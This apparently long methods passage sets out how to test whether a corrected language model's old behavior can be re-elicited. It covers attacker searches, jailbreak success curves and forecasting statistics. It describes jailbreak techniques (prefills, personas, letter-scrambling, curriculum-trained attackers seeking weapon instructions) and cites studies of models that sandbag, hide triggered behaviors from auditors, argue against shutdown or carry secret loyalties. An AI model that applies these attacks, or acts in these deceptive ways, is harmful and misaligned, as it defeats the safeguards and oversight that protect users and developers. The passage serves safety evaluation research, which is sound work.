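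Anthropic describes a model organism that was trained to exploit biases in reward models (the programs that score answers during training) and that withstood black-box attacks, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues, examines models that sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests. Black-box methods could not reliably distinguish these models from less able ones, but further training reliably restored the sandbagging models' full performance. A failed search for inputs that bring out a behavior is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost it, especially if the model has learned to hide it.

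### Testing the searcher

Before relying on a search that found nothing, the tester should check that the search can find the behavior in a model known to have it. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) included this check in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*. They looked for prompts that would make Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-120B give instructions for making nerve agents, explosives or illegal drugs. They also trained a second version of each model to comply with harmful requests, so that it had the same knowledge but rarely refused.

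They first ran an investigator with no reinforcement learning on the original and weakened versions of each model. For each model, they chose four substances that this investigator could get only from the weakened version. They then trained new investigators on a curriculum that started with the weakened version, moved through four blends of the two versions, and ended with the original.

| Model | Weakened version, untrained investigator: success within 16 attempts | Original, untrained investigator | Original, trained investigator: average success per attempt |
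|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 89–99% | 0 in about 5,100 attempts | 0.4–50% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | over 99.7% | 0 in 5,120 attempts | 26–61% |

Each range covers the four substances, and the last column for Gemma comes from tests in which it answered without reasoning first. No successes in 5,120 attempts means, with 95% confidence, that the untrained investigator's success rate was below about 0.06%. This bound is tight but applies only to that investigator, since another succeeded in a quarter to three fifths of its attempts on the same model.

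Burzyński and colleagues also trained investigators directly against the original models, with the same budget of 25,600 attempts (400 training steps of 64 attempts each). These investigators never succeeded against Gemma, and they succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B for only one of the four substances. Budget alone therefore does not explain the difference, and the curriculum gave some investigators early successes to learn from.

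The two versions of the model allow four combinations of results.

| Weakened version | Original model | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Failure | The search or the judge may not work, or the model may be unable to show the behavior. The failure on the original means little. |
| Success | Failure | The search and the judge work on an easy target. The original resists this search, but may not resist a better one. |
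| Success | Success | The attack works on the original, and the tester can go on to measure the background rate. |
| Failure | Success | The tester should suspect a scoring error, a mix-up of models, or an attack that depends on some detail of the original. |

Burzyński and colleagues ran into the first case with one nerve agent, for which even the weakened Gemma gave no high-scoring answers. They left it out of the main experiments. If they had kept it, a failed attack on the original model could have meant that the model lacked the knowledge rather than that it resisted the attack.

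A refusal-weakened version is the right check when the correction taught the model to refuse. For a habit that has little to do with refusals, such as writing in capitals, the uncorrected model is the better choice. But it may be too easy a target, since it might write in capitals in response to almost any prompt. A tester with access to the weights could adapt the curriculum idea by blending the corrected and uncorrected models in different proportions, then reporting how weak the habit can become before the search misses it. This too is only a partial check, because a blend may not behave like a model that was incompletely corrected.

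A search can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the target. The investigator model, Qwen3.5-9B, refused 91.8% of harmful requests at first, and Burzyński and colleagues report that it often declined to write attacks at all. They tried the propensity bound on a single substance with 17 combinations of settings, and 15 never succeeded. One of the other two succeeded in 20% of attempts. On another substance, three curriculum training runs with the same settings had success rates ranging from 0% to 26%. One failed run is therefore not enough to show that a model is robust.

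The ranking of methods can change too. When Burzyński and colleagues trained each investigator on eight substances at once and tested it on 39 others, the propensity bound beat the curriculum on Gemma, by 60.0% to 44.2%. On GPT-OSS-120B, even direct training reached 56.4%, perhaps because the easier substances acted as a curriculum for the harder ones. A tester who can run only one search might train the investigator on several behaviors of varying difficulty.

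The tester should also know which attacks the automated attacker was trained on. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained at large scale and used to make its GPT-5.6 model more robust, mainly against prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads. The attacker had less training on multi-turn attacks and on jailbreaks that seek prohibited content, so its failures with those attacks would be weaker evidence that the old behavior can't be brought out. As with prefills, an attacker used during the correction should not also be used to test the result.

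### Which model to search

The tester must also decide what the search should try to maximize. Suppose two attacks are available for bringing back capitals, with these rates:

| Attack | Corrected model | Never-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to write in capitals | 95% | 94% |
| The telegraph-operator persona | 30% | 1% |

A search on the corrected model alone would choose the direct instruction, because 95% is the higher rate. This kind of search takes little compute and is enough for a developer who only wants to know whether a user can get the behavior at all. But it favors attacks that work on any model, and it doesn't test how well an attack designed for the never-trained model would work on that model. One remedy is to penalize direct requests. The judge in *BLOOM-WILT* gives a lower score when the attacker's messages simply tell the model to show the behavior.

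A separate search on each model, with the same budget, would find attacks that succeed 95% of the time on one and 94% on the other. This is the fair way to test whether the behavior is easier to bring out of the corrected model, and here it is not. But the comparison would miss the persona, which is better evidence that some of the habit survived. Separate searches therefore tend to understate how much of the old behavior remains when some blunt attack works on every model. The results also depend on luck in both searches, so the tester should repeat each one several times.

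The third option is to search for the largest difference between the two models, which would select the persona, whose gap is 29 points. *Diff Mining* (2026) gives a reason to compare models this way, because small changes in word probabilities can reveal the effects of training even on text unrelated to the behavior. The method lists the words whose probabilities most often change by a large amount, and a tester could use these as clues for writing prompts. Goodfire's *Model diff amplification* exaggerates how training changed a model's word probabilities, so that rare behaviors appear more often. As with other altered sampling, the tester would then have to confirm any finding on the unaltered model.

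A search for differences between two models may miss the behavior being tested and find other differences instead. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared a Gemma model trained to assume that its user was female with the model it came from. Two automated methods found real differences, such as how clearly the models structured their explanations, but these were side effects of the training. The hidden assumption rarely showed up on the 1,000 prompts used. In a test of a correction, the judge should therefore score only the old behavior.

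Even then, the search will favor prompts on which the never-trained model does unusually badly, either consistently or by chance. The tester can measure this effect by running the same search for differences between the correction-only and never-trained models, neither of which had the flaw. If the search finds a gap of 25 points between those two models, a gap of 29 points in the real comparison is not convincing.

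These searches serve different purposes, so a tester with the resources should run more than one. Separate searches with equal budgets are suited to measuring how hard the behavior is to bring out. To check whether any of the behavior is left, the tester can use a search for differences, provided they treat its results as candidates and measure them again.

### Re-testing the winning prompts

Any search that keeps the best of many prompts will keep some that were only lucky. Suppose a tester tries 500 prompts on the corrected model, samples 20 replies to each, and every prompt has a true rate of 1%. The chance that a given prompt produces the behavior at least twice, an observed rate of 10% or more, is

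1 − 0.99^20 − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99^19 ≈ 0.017

With 500 prompts, about 8 will reach 10% by luck, and there is a 39% chance that at least one will reach 15%. A tester who reported only the best prompt would overstate its rate at least tenfold, even though the search had found no stronger attack.

The remedy is to sample the winning prompts again and discard the scores that selected them. With 200 fresh replies to each of the 8 prompts, a prompt with a true success rate of 1% would succeed about 2 times, and one with a rate of 10% about 20 times. This takes 1,600 more calls, compared with 10,000 for the search. Chowdhury and colleagues similarly resampled many replies for *WeirdChat* to estimate how often each behavior appeared, and found rates ranging from 1% of replies to almost all of them.

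The tester should run the 8 winning prompts again on the corrected model and on every control, including the uncorrected and correction-only models, with the same number of new samples for each. If the corrected and never-trained models both have a true rate of 1%, but the tester takes new samples only from the never-trained model, the comparison will be between the corrected model's 10% from the search and 1%. Much of the old habit will seem to have survived, even though the two models behave identically.

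A prompt may also suit only the questions used in the search, and fresh samples don't fix this problem. A persona chosen for its results on 50 mathematics questions might do nothing for questions about history. The tester should set some questions aside before the search begins and use them only for the final measurement. *BLOOM-WILT* chose each method's settings on 15 separate scenarios before comparing the methods on the main 100. If a persona works on the search questions but not on the reserved ones, the tester can still report it as a narrow recovery, then confirm it on new questions of the same kind.

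Search also finds prompts whose replies the judge mislabels, and resampling will not remove these errors. An early judge for *WeirdChat* counted advice to apply ice to the skin as encouraging self-harm. Such an error might matter little in a random sample of replies, but a search rewards every prompt that triggers it and soon produces more of those prompts. Chowdhury and colleagues had people review transcripts that the search had found, then revised the judge's instructions until its labels consistently matched the reviewers'. A tester should do the same before the final measurement, and rescore every model's replies with the revised judge.

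## Elicitation curves and what they predict

A recovery rate applies only to the budget at which the tester measured it. An elicitation curve plots the rate at every budget from one attempt upward, which shows how fast the rate rises and whether it is still rising when the test ends. Testers can also extend the curve to forecast results at budgets larger than they can test, but the forecast's accuracy depends on the assumptions used to extend it.

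### Drawing a curve from logged attempts

Suppose a tester assigns the telegraph-operator persona, asks each question n times, and logs every reply. If c of the n replies to a question came back in capitals, the chance that N replies drawn at random from the log include at least one in capitals is

1 − C(n − c, N) ÷ C(n, N)

where C(n, N) is the number of ways to choose N replies from n. The curve's height at N is the average of this figure over all the questions. Here is a very small example with three questions and ten replies to each.

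| Replies in capitals | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 78% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Average (the curve) | 20% | 33% | 50% | 67% |

The formula requires that attempts be independent and that the tester continue after the first success. For other attacks, the tester counts the questions with at least one success in the first N attempts. This gives a rougher curve because it uses only one ordering of the attempts.

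The curve also needs a confidence interval, which the tester should calculate by resampling questions rather than replies. For a test of 100 questions, a program draws 100 questions at random with repeats allowed, keeps all the replies to each question together, and recalculates the whole curve. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the values at each N form the interval.

Resampling replies can make a result look far more precise than it is. Suppose the tester asks 100 questions 100 times each, and one question always produces capitals while the others never do. Resampling the 10,000 replies as if they were independent gives a rate of 1% with an interval of 0.8% to 1.2%. Resampling the questions instead gives an interval of 0% to 3%, because the result depends on one question.

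### Same first point, different curves

The same overall single-attempt rate can lead to very different curves, depending on how the chance of success varies across questions. If every question has a 1% chance of producing capitals, the recovery rate at 100 attempts is 63%. If, as in the last example, 1% of questions always produce them and the rest never do, the recovery rate is still 1%. In the second case, the developer can next look for whatever is unusual about the few questions that bring the habit back. That search would find nothing in the first case, because every question is equally likely to produce capitals.

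Real models' elicitation curves can start low and then rise steeply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several open models with no jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B always picked the likeliest next token, each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. Some of those replies may have been wrongly scored as harmful.

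If p is a question's chance of success at one attempt, averaging the formula for repeated attempts over all the questions, written E, gives the general form of the curve:

recovery rate at N = 1 − E[(1 − p)^N]

At large N, the questions that have not yet brought out the old behavior are mostly those with p below about 1/N. A question with a 1% chance per attempt will almost always bring it out within 1,000 attempts, while one with a 0.01% chance will fail to do so 90% of the time. The right-hand end of the curve therefore depends on how many questions have a very small p, and the average at one attempt gives almost no information about that number.

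### The Beta model

To extend a curve beyond the data, the tester has to assume something about how p varies between questions. A common choice is the Beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, α and β, and a mean of α ÷ (α + β). Its density is proportional to p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1). Multiplying this by (1 − p)^N gives the same expression with β + N in place of β, so the average has an exact solution:

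E[(1 − p)^N] = B(α, β + N) ÷ B(α, β) ≈ [Γ(α + β) ÷ Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

B is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The approximation holds for large N, where the failure rate falls as a power of the number of attempts and α sets how fast it falls. Ten times as many attempts cut the failure rate to a tenth if α = 1, but only to about 79% of its previous value if α = 0.1.

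The table shows two Beta distributions between the extremes of the earlier example. All four cases have the same single-attempt rate.

| How the chance varies between questions | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every question has a 1% chance | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99% |
| Beta, α = 1 and β = 99 | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| Beta, α = 0.1 and β = 9.9 | 1% | 7% | 22% | 37% |
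| 1% of questions always succeed | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested how well this model forecasts jailbreaks. They made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests, for every combination of three jailbreaks, two target models and two judges. They then used only 100 of the logged attempts per request to forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts.

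Their best method uses the fitted α to extend the curve from the last measured point:

success at N ≈ 1 − (1 − success at n) × (n ÷ N)^α

For example, if 40% of requests still fail after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 20% should still fail after 1,000. Across the 12 combinations, the forecasts missed by an average of 1.66 percentage points.

A simpler method, which takes each request's observed rate as its true rate, missed by an average of 12.04 points and never forecast too high. It underestimates because some requests succeed too rarely to show up in 100 attempts. A request with a 0.5% chance per attempt has a 61% chance of producing no successes in 100, and the simpler method then forecasts that it will never succeed, even though it almost certainly would in 1,000 attempts.

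The fitted values also explain why one attack can overtake another. On GPT-4.1-mini, a model trained to write adversarial text had a higher success rate on the first attempt than Best-of-N, which scrambles the letters of the request at random. By 15 attempts Best-of-N was ahead, and at 1,000 it led by 93% to 75%. Best-of-N had an α of 0.37, and the other attack had an α of 0.16. Feng and colleagues remark that a small α means fast growth, but their formula and these results imply the opposite.

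In a simulation with a fixed total of 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely by making about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 requests. A tester who wants a forecast should therefore write more requests before adding many more attempts at each one.

The largest forecasting error was for Best-of-N on GPT-4.1-mini, where the forecast was 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. Forecasts were more often too low than too high, and underestimates are the more dangerous error for a developer. The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in 9 of the 12 combinations.

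A more basic problem is that testers can't use the Beta model to find out whether a corrected AI model's old behavior can still appear at all. Under any Beta distribution, every question has some chance of success, so the forecast always climbs to 100% if the budget is large enough. Feng and colleagues describe a variant in which a fraction π of questions never succeeds, so the curve levels off at 1 − π. Testers can't determine π from the data alone, because 100 failed attempts look the same whether a question's true chance of success is zero or one in 100,000. They should fit both versions and report how far apart the forecasts are.

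### Earlier power laws

Researchers were fitting power laws to attack curves before anyone derived one from a Beta distribution. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, noticed that their results for text, image and audio attacks lay close to the curve

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

When the success rate is close to 1, −log(success rate) is almost equal to the failure rate, so b plays the same role as α. At low success rates the two formulas differ.

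Hughes and colleagues fitted this curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to forecast the success rate at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The average error was 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low when the final success rate was high. The error bars came from resampling attempts at the same 159 requests, so they leave out the variation between different sets of requests.

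The curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flattened at large budgets, as if some requests could never succeed. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to their own procedure. The attack stopped on a request as soon as the automatic judge reported a success. When people later rejected some of those successes, the requests counted as failures even though the attack had not used its full budget on them. Before treating a plateau in a corrected model's curve as a sign that the behavior is gone, a tester should check that the attack used its full budget on every request counted as a failure.

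### New prompts and new replies

"A hundred attempts" can mean one reply to each of 100 personas or 100 replies to a single persona, and the two can give different curves. Suppose half of all possible personas bring back capitals 20% of the time and the other half never do. Ten random personas with one reply each succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. One random persona with ten replies succeeds at least once only 45% of the time, because half the time the chosen persona never works.

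Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, separates these two budgets. With N variants of a prompt and M replies to each, the success rate is

success rate = average over requests of {1 − [average over variants of (1 − p)^M]^N}

where p now depends on both the request and the variant. The variants came from random noise added to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which requires access to the model's weights. On two Qwen2.5 models, Biroli ran 400 harmful requests with 100 variants and 300 replies per variant, then ran a separate test with 10,000 variants and one reply each.

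The long test contradicts a fixed power law. Under a power law, the failure rate plotted against the number of attempts on logarithmic axes approaches a straight line with slope −α. On Qwen2.5-7B the curve kept getting steeper, with a slope of −0.33 at 30 attempts, −0.63 at 300 and −0.89 at 3,000. A forecast that fixes the slope at its early value overestimates the later failure rate, which may be why both earlier teams' forecasts of the success rate tended to be too low.

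Biroli replaced the Beta distribution of success probabilities with a log-normal one, which implies fewer extremely hard requests. After fitting both to results with up to 100 variants, Biroli compared their forecasts with the measured failure rates at up to 10,000. The log-normal forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta forecasts by about 1.7 on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen and 1.9 on the 7-billion one. On the smaller Qwen, the two were equally accurate up to about 300 variants. The choice of distribution may hardly matter for forecasts a few times beyond the data, but it clearly matters for forecasts a hundred times beyond it.

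The far end of a curve can depend on a single request. Once every other request has almost certainly succeeded, the remaining failure rate is (1 − p)^N divided by the number of requests, where p is the chance that one attempt at the hardest request succeeds and N is the number of attempts. This rate falls exponentially. Biroli argues that the drop is a side effect of a finite test set, and shows that it moves to larger budgets as the set grows. Other researchers had interpreted it as a change in how attacks scale. Testers should report how many requests have not succeeded at the largest budgets, and avoid fitting a curve to a section that depends on only one or two requests.

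Scoring errors also distort that stretch the most. Biroli checked 97 replies that only the main judge had flagged, all to the 20 hardest requests, and found just 2 that were harmful, so the end of that curve mostly reflected the judge's mistakes. The forecasts were about as accurate under a stricter judge, but the fitted values changed a great deal.

Biroli's model assumes that variants are drawn independently and in the same way each time, so it doesn't cover attacks that are adjusted based on earlier replies. Biroli also tested only two kinds of noise, the second of which scrambled letters. Personas written by a person or another model differ in meaning, unlike variants made with either kind of noise, so nobody knows yet whether their curves bend in the same way.

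### Rare failures among many conversations

The forecasts so far concern more attempts at the same questions. A developer may also want to know what will happen when users ask a hundred times as many different questions as the test contained. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts this from the test questions with the highest elicitation probabilities. A question's elicitation probability is the chance that one reply to it shows the behavior. Even if no reply in the test showed the behavior, some questions will have higher probabilities than others, and the highest probabilities tend to rise predictably as the number of questions grows.

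The method comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each one is. They fit a straight line to these points and extend it. A straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies log p by the same fraction.

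For example, suppose the best query in 100 has a chance of 10^−4 of bringing back the old behavior, and the best in 1,000 has a chance of 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, the chance is 10^−2.25, or about 0.6%, for the best query in 10,000, and 10^−1.69, or about 2%, for the best in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on queries that a version of Claude had written about how to make 19 dangerous substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings they tried, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries and not just the most dangerous ones, were too low 72% of the time.

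In a second experiment, which had no attacker, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions for an application, such as to act as a health assistant) and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average. This experiment is closer to testing a corrected model in ordinary use, though a multiple-choice answer may not match what a model does when it can write freely.

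In most experiments on dangerous substances, the elicitation probability was the model's probability of writing one particular harmful sentence. Calculating this takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same answer. Estimating the chance of any harmful answer by ordinary sampling takes thousands of replies per query when the chance is small.

Angell and colleagues reduce this cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sample replies from that version, and weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it:

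estimated probability = average of [harmful (1 or 0) × P(reply, original) ÷ P(reply, unsafe version)]

If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful reply, that reply counts as one thousandth. This weighting makes the estimate apply to the original model, even though the samples come from the unsafe version. The method matched the accuracy of estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

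The method requires access to the weights. It also works badly if the unsafe version rarely writes the kinds of harmful replies the original would. For a corrected model, the version from before the correction is an obvious substitute for the unsafe version because it already shows the old behavior, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on a sample of 100 requests, with 100 replies per wording. It gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording, and to 61% in their most dangerous rewording. A curve built from one wording per request can therefore badly understate how often users will get harmful answers.

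Finally, they used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the highest probabilities among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. Predicting results for new requests would be harder.

### When the attack changes

These forecasts all assume that future attempts will come from the same source as the logged ones. Feng and colleagues describe α and β as properties of one set of requests under one combination of attack, model and judge. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they did not study attackers who adapt. There is no reason to expect an old curve to hold for a new kind of attack.

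In Hughes and colleagues' work, for example, scrambling letters took about 6,000 attempts per request to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers then put a long series of examples of a model complying with harmful requests before each request. This technique worked on only 6.3% of requests on its own, but combined with scrambling it reached 74% after 274 attempts. Even a perfectly accurate extension of the first curve would have overestimated the number of attempts an attacker needed by more than twentyfold.

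The change can be even more abrupt with automated search. Burzyński and colleagues' untrained investigator never succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B, and extending its flat curve would not have predicted how often the trained investigators succeeded.

A tester can check the assumed shape of the curve without collecting new data, by fitting the curve to the first tenth of the log and comparing the forecast with the rest. To find out whether a different attack would do better, the tester has to run different attacks. A forecast is most useful for narrower purposes, such as deciding whether a larger run of the same attack is worthwhile or estimating how often a known flaw will appear as use grows.

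### What to report

The main figure should show the curves for the corrected model and all its controls on the same axes, with the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale and an interval around each curve. The never-trained model's curve usually rises too, so plotting the corrected model's curve alone would hide how much of its rise comes from repeated attempts.

A table can accompany the figure. This one contains invented results for the capitals example, with 100 attempts at each question and forecasts from a Beta model.

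| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Attempts to reach 50% | Forecast for 1,000 (not tested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 50% | 91% | 99% | 1 | over 99% |
| Corrected | 5% | 34% | 84% | 19 | 98% |
| Never-trained | 1% | 9% | 50% | 99 | 91% |
| Correction-only | 0.5% | 5% | 33% | not reached in 100 | 83% |

The column for reaching 50% is often easier to interpret than the rates, because it shows how much work an attacker would have to do. The tester should choose the thresholds before the test and use several, such as 10%, 50% and 90%, since curves can cross. If a model doesn't reach a threshold, the table should give the largest budget tested instead of a forecast.

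Feng and colleagues do offer a formula for forecasting the budget that a threshold requires:

N ≈ n × [(1 − success at n) ÷ (1 − threshold)]^(1 ÷ α)

Forecasts based on 200 attempts per request gave budgets of 466, 382 and 197 attempts for a 95% success rate, and the true figures were 484, 320 and 223. But none of these is far beyond the 200 attempts used to make the forecasts. When α is small, the exponent 1 ÷ α magnifies any error. If 35% of questions still fail after 100 attempts, reaching 95% success takes about 1.7 million attempts with α = 0.2 and 240,000 with α = 0.25, and a tester may well be unable to distinguish those two values of α.

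The caption or methods section should give the number of questions, the number that never produced the behavior, the attempts at each question, and whether each attempt used a new prompt or only a new reply. The figure should mark the largest budget tested with a vertical line, with solid curves before it and dashed ones after. The dashed part needs its own, wider interval and the name of the statistical model that produced it. If the tester fitted more than one model, such as a Beta model with and without questions that never succeed, the figure should show both. The text should also state how far the forecast goes beyond the data. Feng and colleagues and Hughes and colleagues checked their forecasts at about ten times the budget they had fitted, and Biroli at a hundred times, always with the same attack.

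## Finding the attack strength that separates corrected from never-trained models

The elicitation curves of a corrected model and a never-trained one often both start near zero and, if the attack runs long enough, both end near 100%. A tester who measures only at one end may conclude that the models behave alike, even if they differ widely in between.

### Too few attempts and too many

Suppose the telegraph-operator persona brings out capitals in 0.1% of the never-trained model's replies and 1% of the corrected model's, whatever the question. After N independent attempts at each question, the gap between the two recovery rates is

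(1 − 0.001)^N − (1 − 0.01)^N = 0.999^N − 0.99^N

| Attempts per question | Never-trained | Corrected | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 8.6 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | 53.9 |
| 255 | 22.5% | 92.3% | 69.8 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | over 99.9% | 36.8 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 100% | 0.7 |

With one attempt at each of 100 questions, the tester would expect about one reply in capitals from the corrected model and probably none from the never-trained model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 attempts per question, both models produce capitals on nearly every question. The gap between them is widest at 255 attempts per question.

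For any two small chances, p₀ for the never-trained model and p₁ for the corrected one, the widest gap comes at about

N ≈ ln(p₁ ÷ p₀) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)

The size of the widest gap depends almost entirely on the ratio of the two chances. If the corrected model's chance were 0.2% instead of 1%, the widest gap would be only 25 points, and reaching it would take about 690 attempts. The number of attempts that suits a strong remnant of the old behavior is therefore too small for a weak one, and even with more attempts the weak one produces a smaller gap.

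Real questions differ in how easily they bring out a behavior, which makes the peak in the gap between the corrected and never-trained models lower and broader. The invented results given with the elicitation curves include this variation. In them, the gap was 4 points at one attempt, 25 at 10, 34 at 100 and a forecast 7 at 1,000.

A tester who kept a full log can undo this kind of saturation by reading the curve at a smaller N, or by counting all the replies in capitals instead of the questions that produced at least one. After 5,000 attempts at a question, the corrected model would have produced about 50 such replies and the never-trained model about 5. Neither method helps when the prompt is so strong that a single attempt nearly always succeeds on both models.

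### Prompts that get the same answer from any model

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* gives an example of such prompts. Kane, Jiao and colleagues built five model organisms from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, each with one hidden behavior: endorsing faulty reasoning, leaving out obvious risks, doing only part of a task, arguing against its own shutdown, or recommending a quick fix that does harm later. Each model learned to show its behavior only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the reply. The researchers also trained five matched controls on the same user requests, but always with good answers.

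The researchers tried ten attacks on each pair and sampled 100 replies per attack from each model, for a total of 10,000 replies. In five of the attacks, the user asked about the behavior, and a prefilled reply admitted it and stopped just before giving the reason. The other five dropped the chat format and gave the model the start of a document, such as a bug report, that treated the behavior as fact and stopped just before the cause. The hidden behaviors "leaked" from the model organisms and the controls at indistinguishable rates.

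The wording of the attacks explains most of this. Kane, Jiao and colleagues wrote the prefixes so that any natural continuation would state a mechanism for the behavior instead of refusing. A model that never had the behavior will usually make up a mechanism too if its response already starts with a partial admission. On the scale of prefill settings described earlier, these attacks commit the model almost completely, so the background rate is too high for corrected models to score much above never-trained ones.

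The main text describes a judge deciding whether a neutral auditor would conclude that the model had the behavior, but the judge's instructions in the appendix are looser. Under them, a reply counts as a leak if it admits that the model or AI assistants in general behave this way, describes the behavior recognizably, or offers a plausible cause. A reply explaining why assistants sometimes skip items on a list would count as a leak of laziness, even from a model that finishes every list. The null result is therefore mainly about how the models describe themselves. It is weak evidence about whether a persona or prefill could have made them skip items, because none of the ten attacks gave them a list to work through.

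These models also had not been corrected after learning the behavior. They were designed to show it only under a trigger condition, and their training included many examples of good conduct outside that condition. Correcting an established habit might leave a remnant that is easier or harder to bring out than these models' behavior.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, varied the strength of a test by changing how much the tester knew. They trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user already seemed inclined to commit them. They then tested the models at five levels. At level 1, the tester knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At level 3, the tester knew what kind of user triggered the behavior. At level 4, the tester knew the politician's name but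 not the kind of user, and at level 5, the tester knew both.

Five prompt-based techniques did not expose the loyalty in any trained model at the first three levels. At level 4, direct questioning exposed it in up to 17% of replies (5 of 30) from trained models and in none from untrained models. Level 5 was too strong for the smallest model. An automated auditor held 20 conversations with each version, and Lamerton and Roger found loyal-looking behavior in 40% of those with the trained model and 70% of those with the untrained one. With so few conversations, the reversal may be chance, but these results can't be used to identify the trained model. On the larger models, the auditor's scores began to differ between trained and untrained versions only at level 5, and not on every measure. The most useful strength therefore depends on the model as well as the behavior.

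Changing the politician's name made the strong test informative again. With the techniques at level 5, the trained 7-billion-parameter model showed the loyalty in 18% of replies when the prompts named the right politician and in 4–8% when they named one of four others. A tester checking for capitals can similarly run an equally forceful prompt for a style the model never learned.

Very strong attacks may also add the knowledge they are meant to recover. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* describes a test on a small Llama model that had undergone no unlearning and so had no suppressed knowledge to recover. The researchers fine-tuned a copy until it had memorized the answers to a biology test, then used seven of the questions to optimize a prefix on that copy. When they put the prefix in front of the questions for the original Llama, its accuracy rose from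 39.9% to 53.8%.

They take this as evidence that a prefix can inject knowledge. But the prefix may only have made the model better at picking a letter, since text optimized on seven questions can hardly contain the answers to all the others. Either way, a tester who ran the attack only on an unlearned model might mistake those 14 points for recovered knowledge. The researchers recommend limiting and disclosing an "injection budget", the amount of information an attack may add. For the capitals habit, a rough measure would be the number of capitalized words in the prompt and prefill.

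### Fine-tuning a small share of the parameters

Kane, Jiao and colleagues did find a test that separated their model organisms from the controls, but it required changing the models. In this test, which they call limited-parameter fine-tuning, they trained each model on 450 blatant examples of the behavior, none of which hinted that oversight was absent, and updated only a small, randomly chosen share of the parameters. After 100 training steps, they measured how strongly the model showed the behavior on new prompts.

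The idea is that spreading a behavior a model already has takes less change than teaching it a new one. At a 5% share of parameters, every model organism picked up its own behavior more strongly than its control did. The share affects the gap between the two models in the same way as the number of attempts in the table above. With too few parameters, neither model learns anything, and with too many, both learn the behavior fully and the gap closes. For most of the behaviors, the gap was widest at 3–10%.

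| Comparison | Share of parameters that separated them best |
|---|---|
| Five Qwen3-8B model organisms and their controls | 3–10% for most behaviors, 10–50% for laziness |
| Seven AuditBench models and the original Qwen3-14B | 10–20% |
| Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress, and two models that do not | 15–25% |

The AuditBench comparison is the more demanding one because the training examples only resembled the hidden behavior. For example, for a model that was skeptical of particular AI laws, they urged rapid deployment and dismissed internal safety checks. The method separated all seven models from the original. But the researchers had screened 13 models and kept only those that showed their behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original did. A good correction would leave the behavior much weaker, and nobody has shown that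 the method can detect it at that level.

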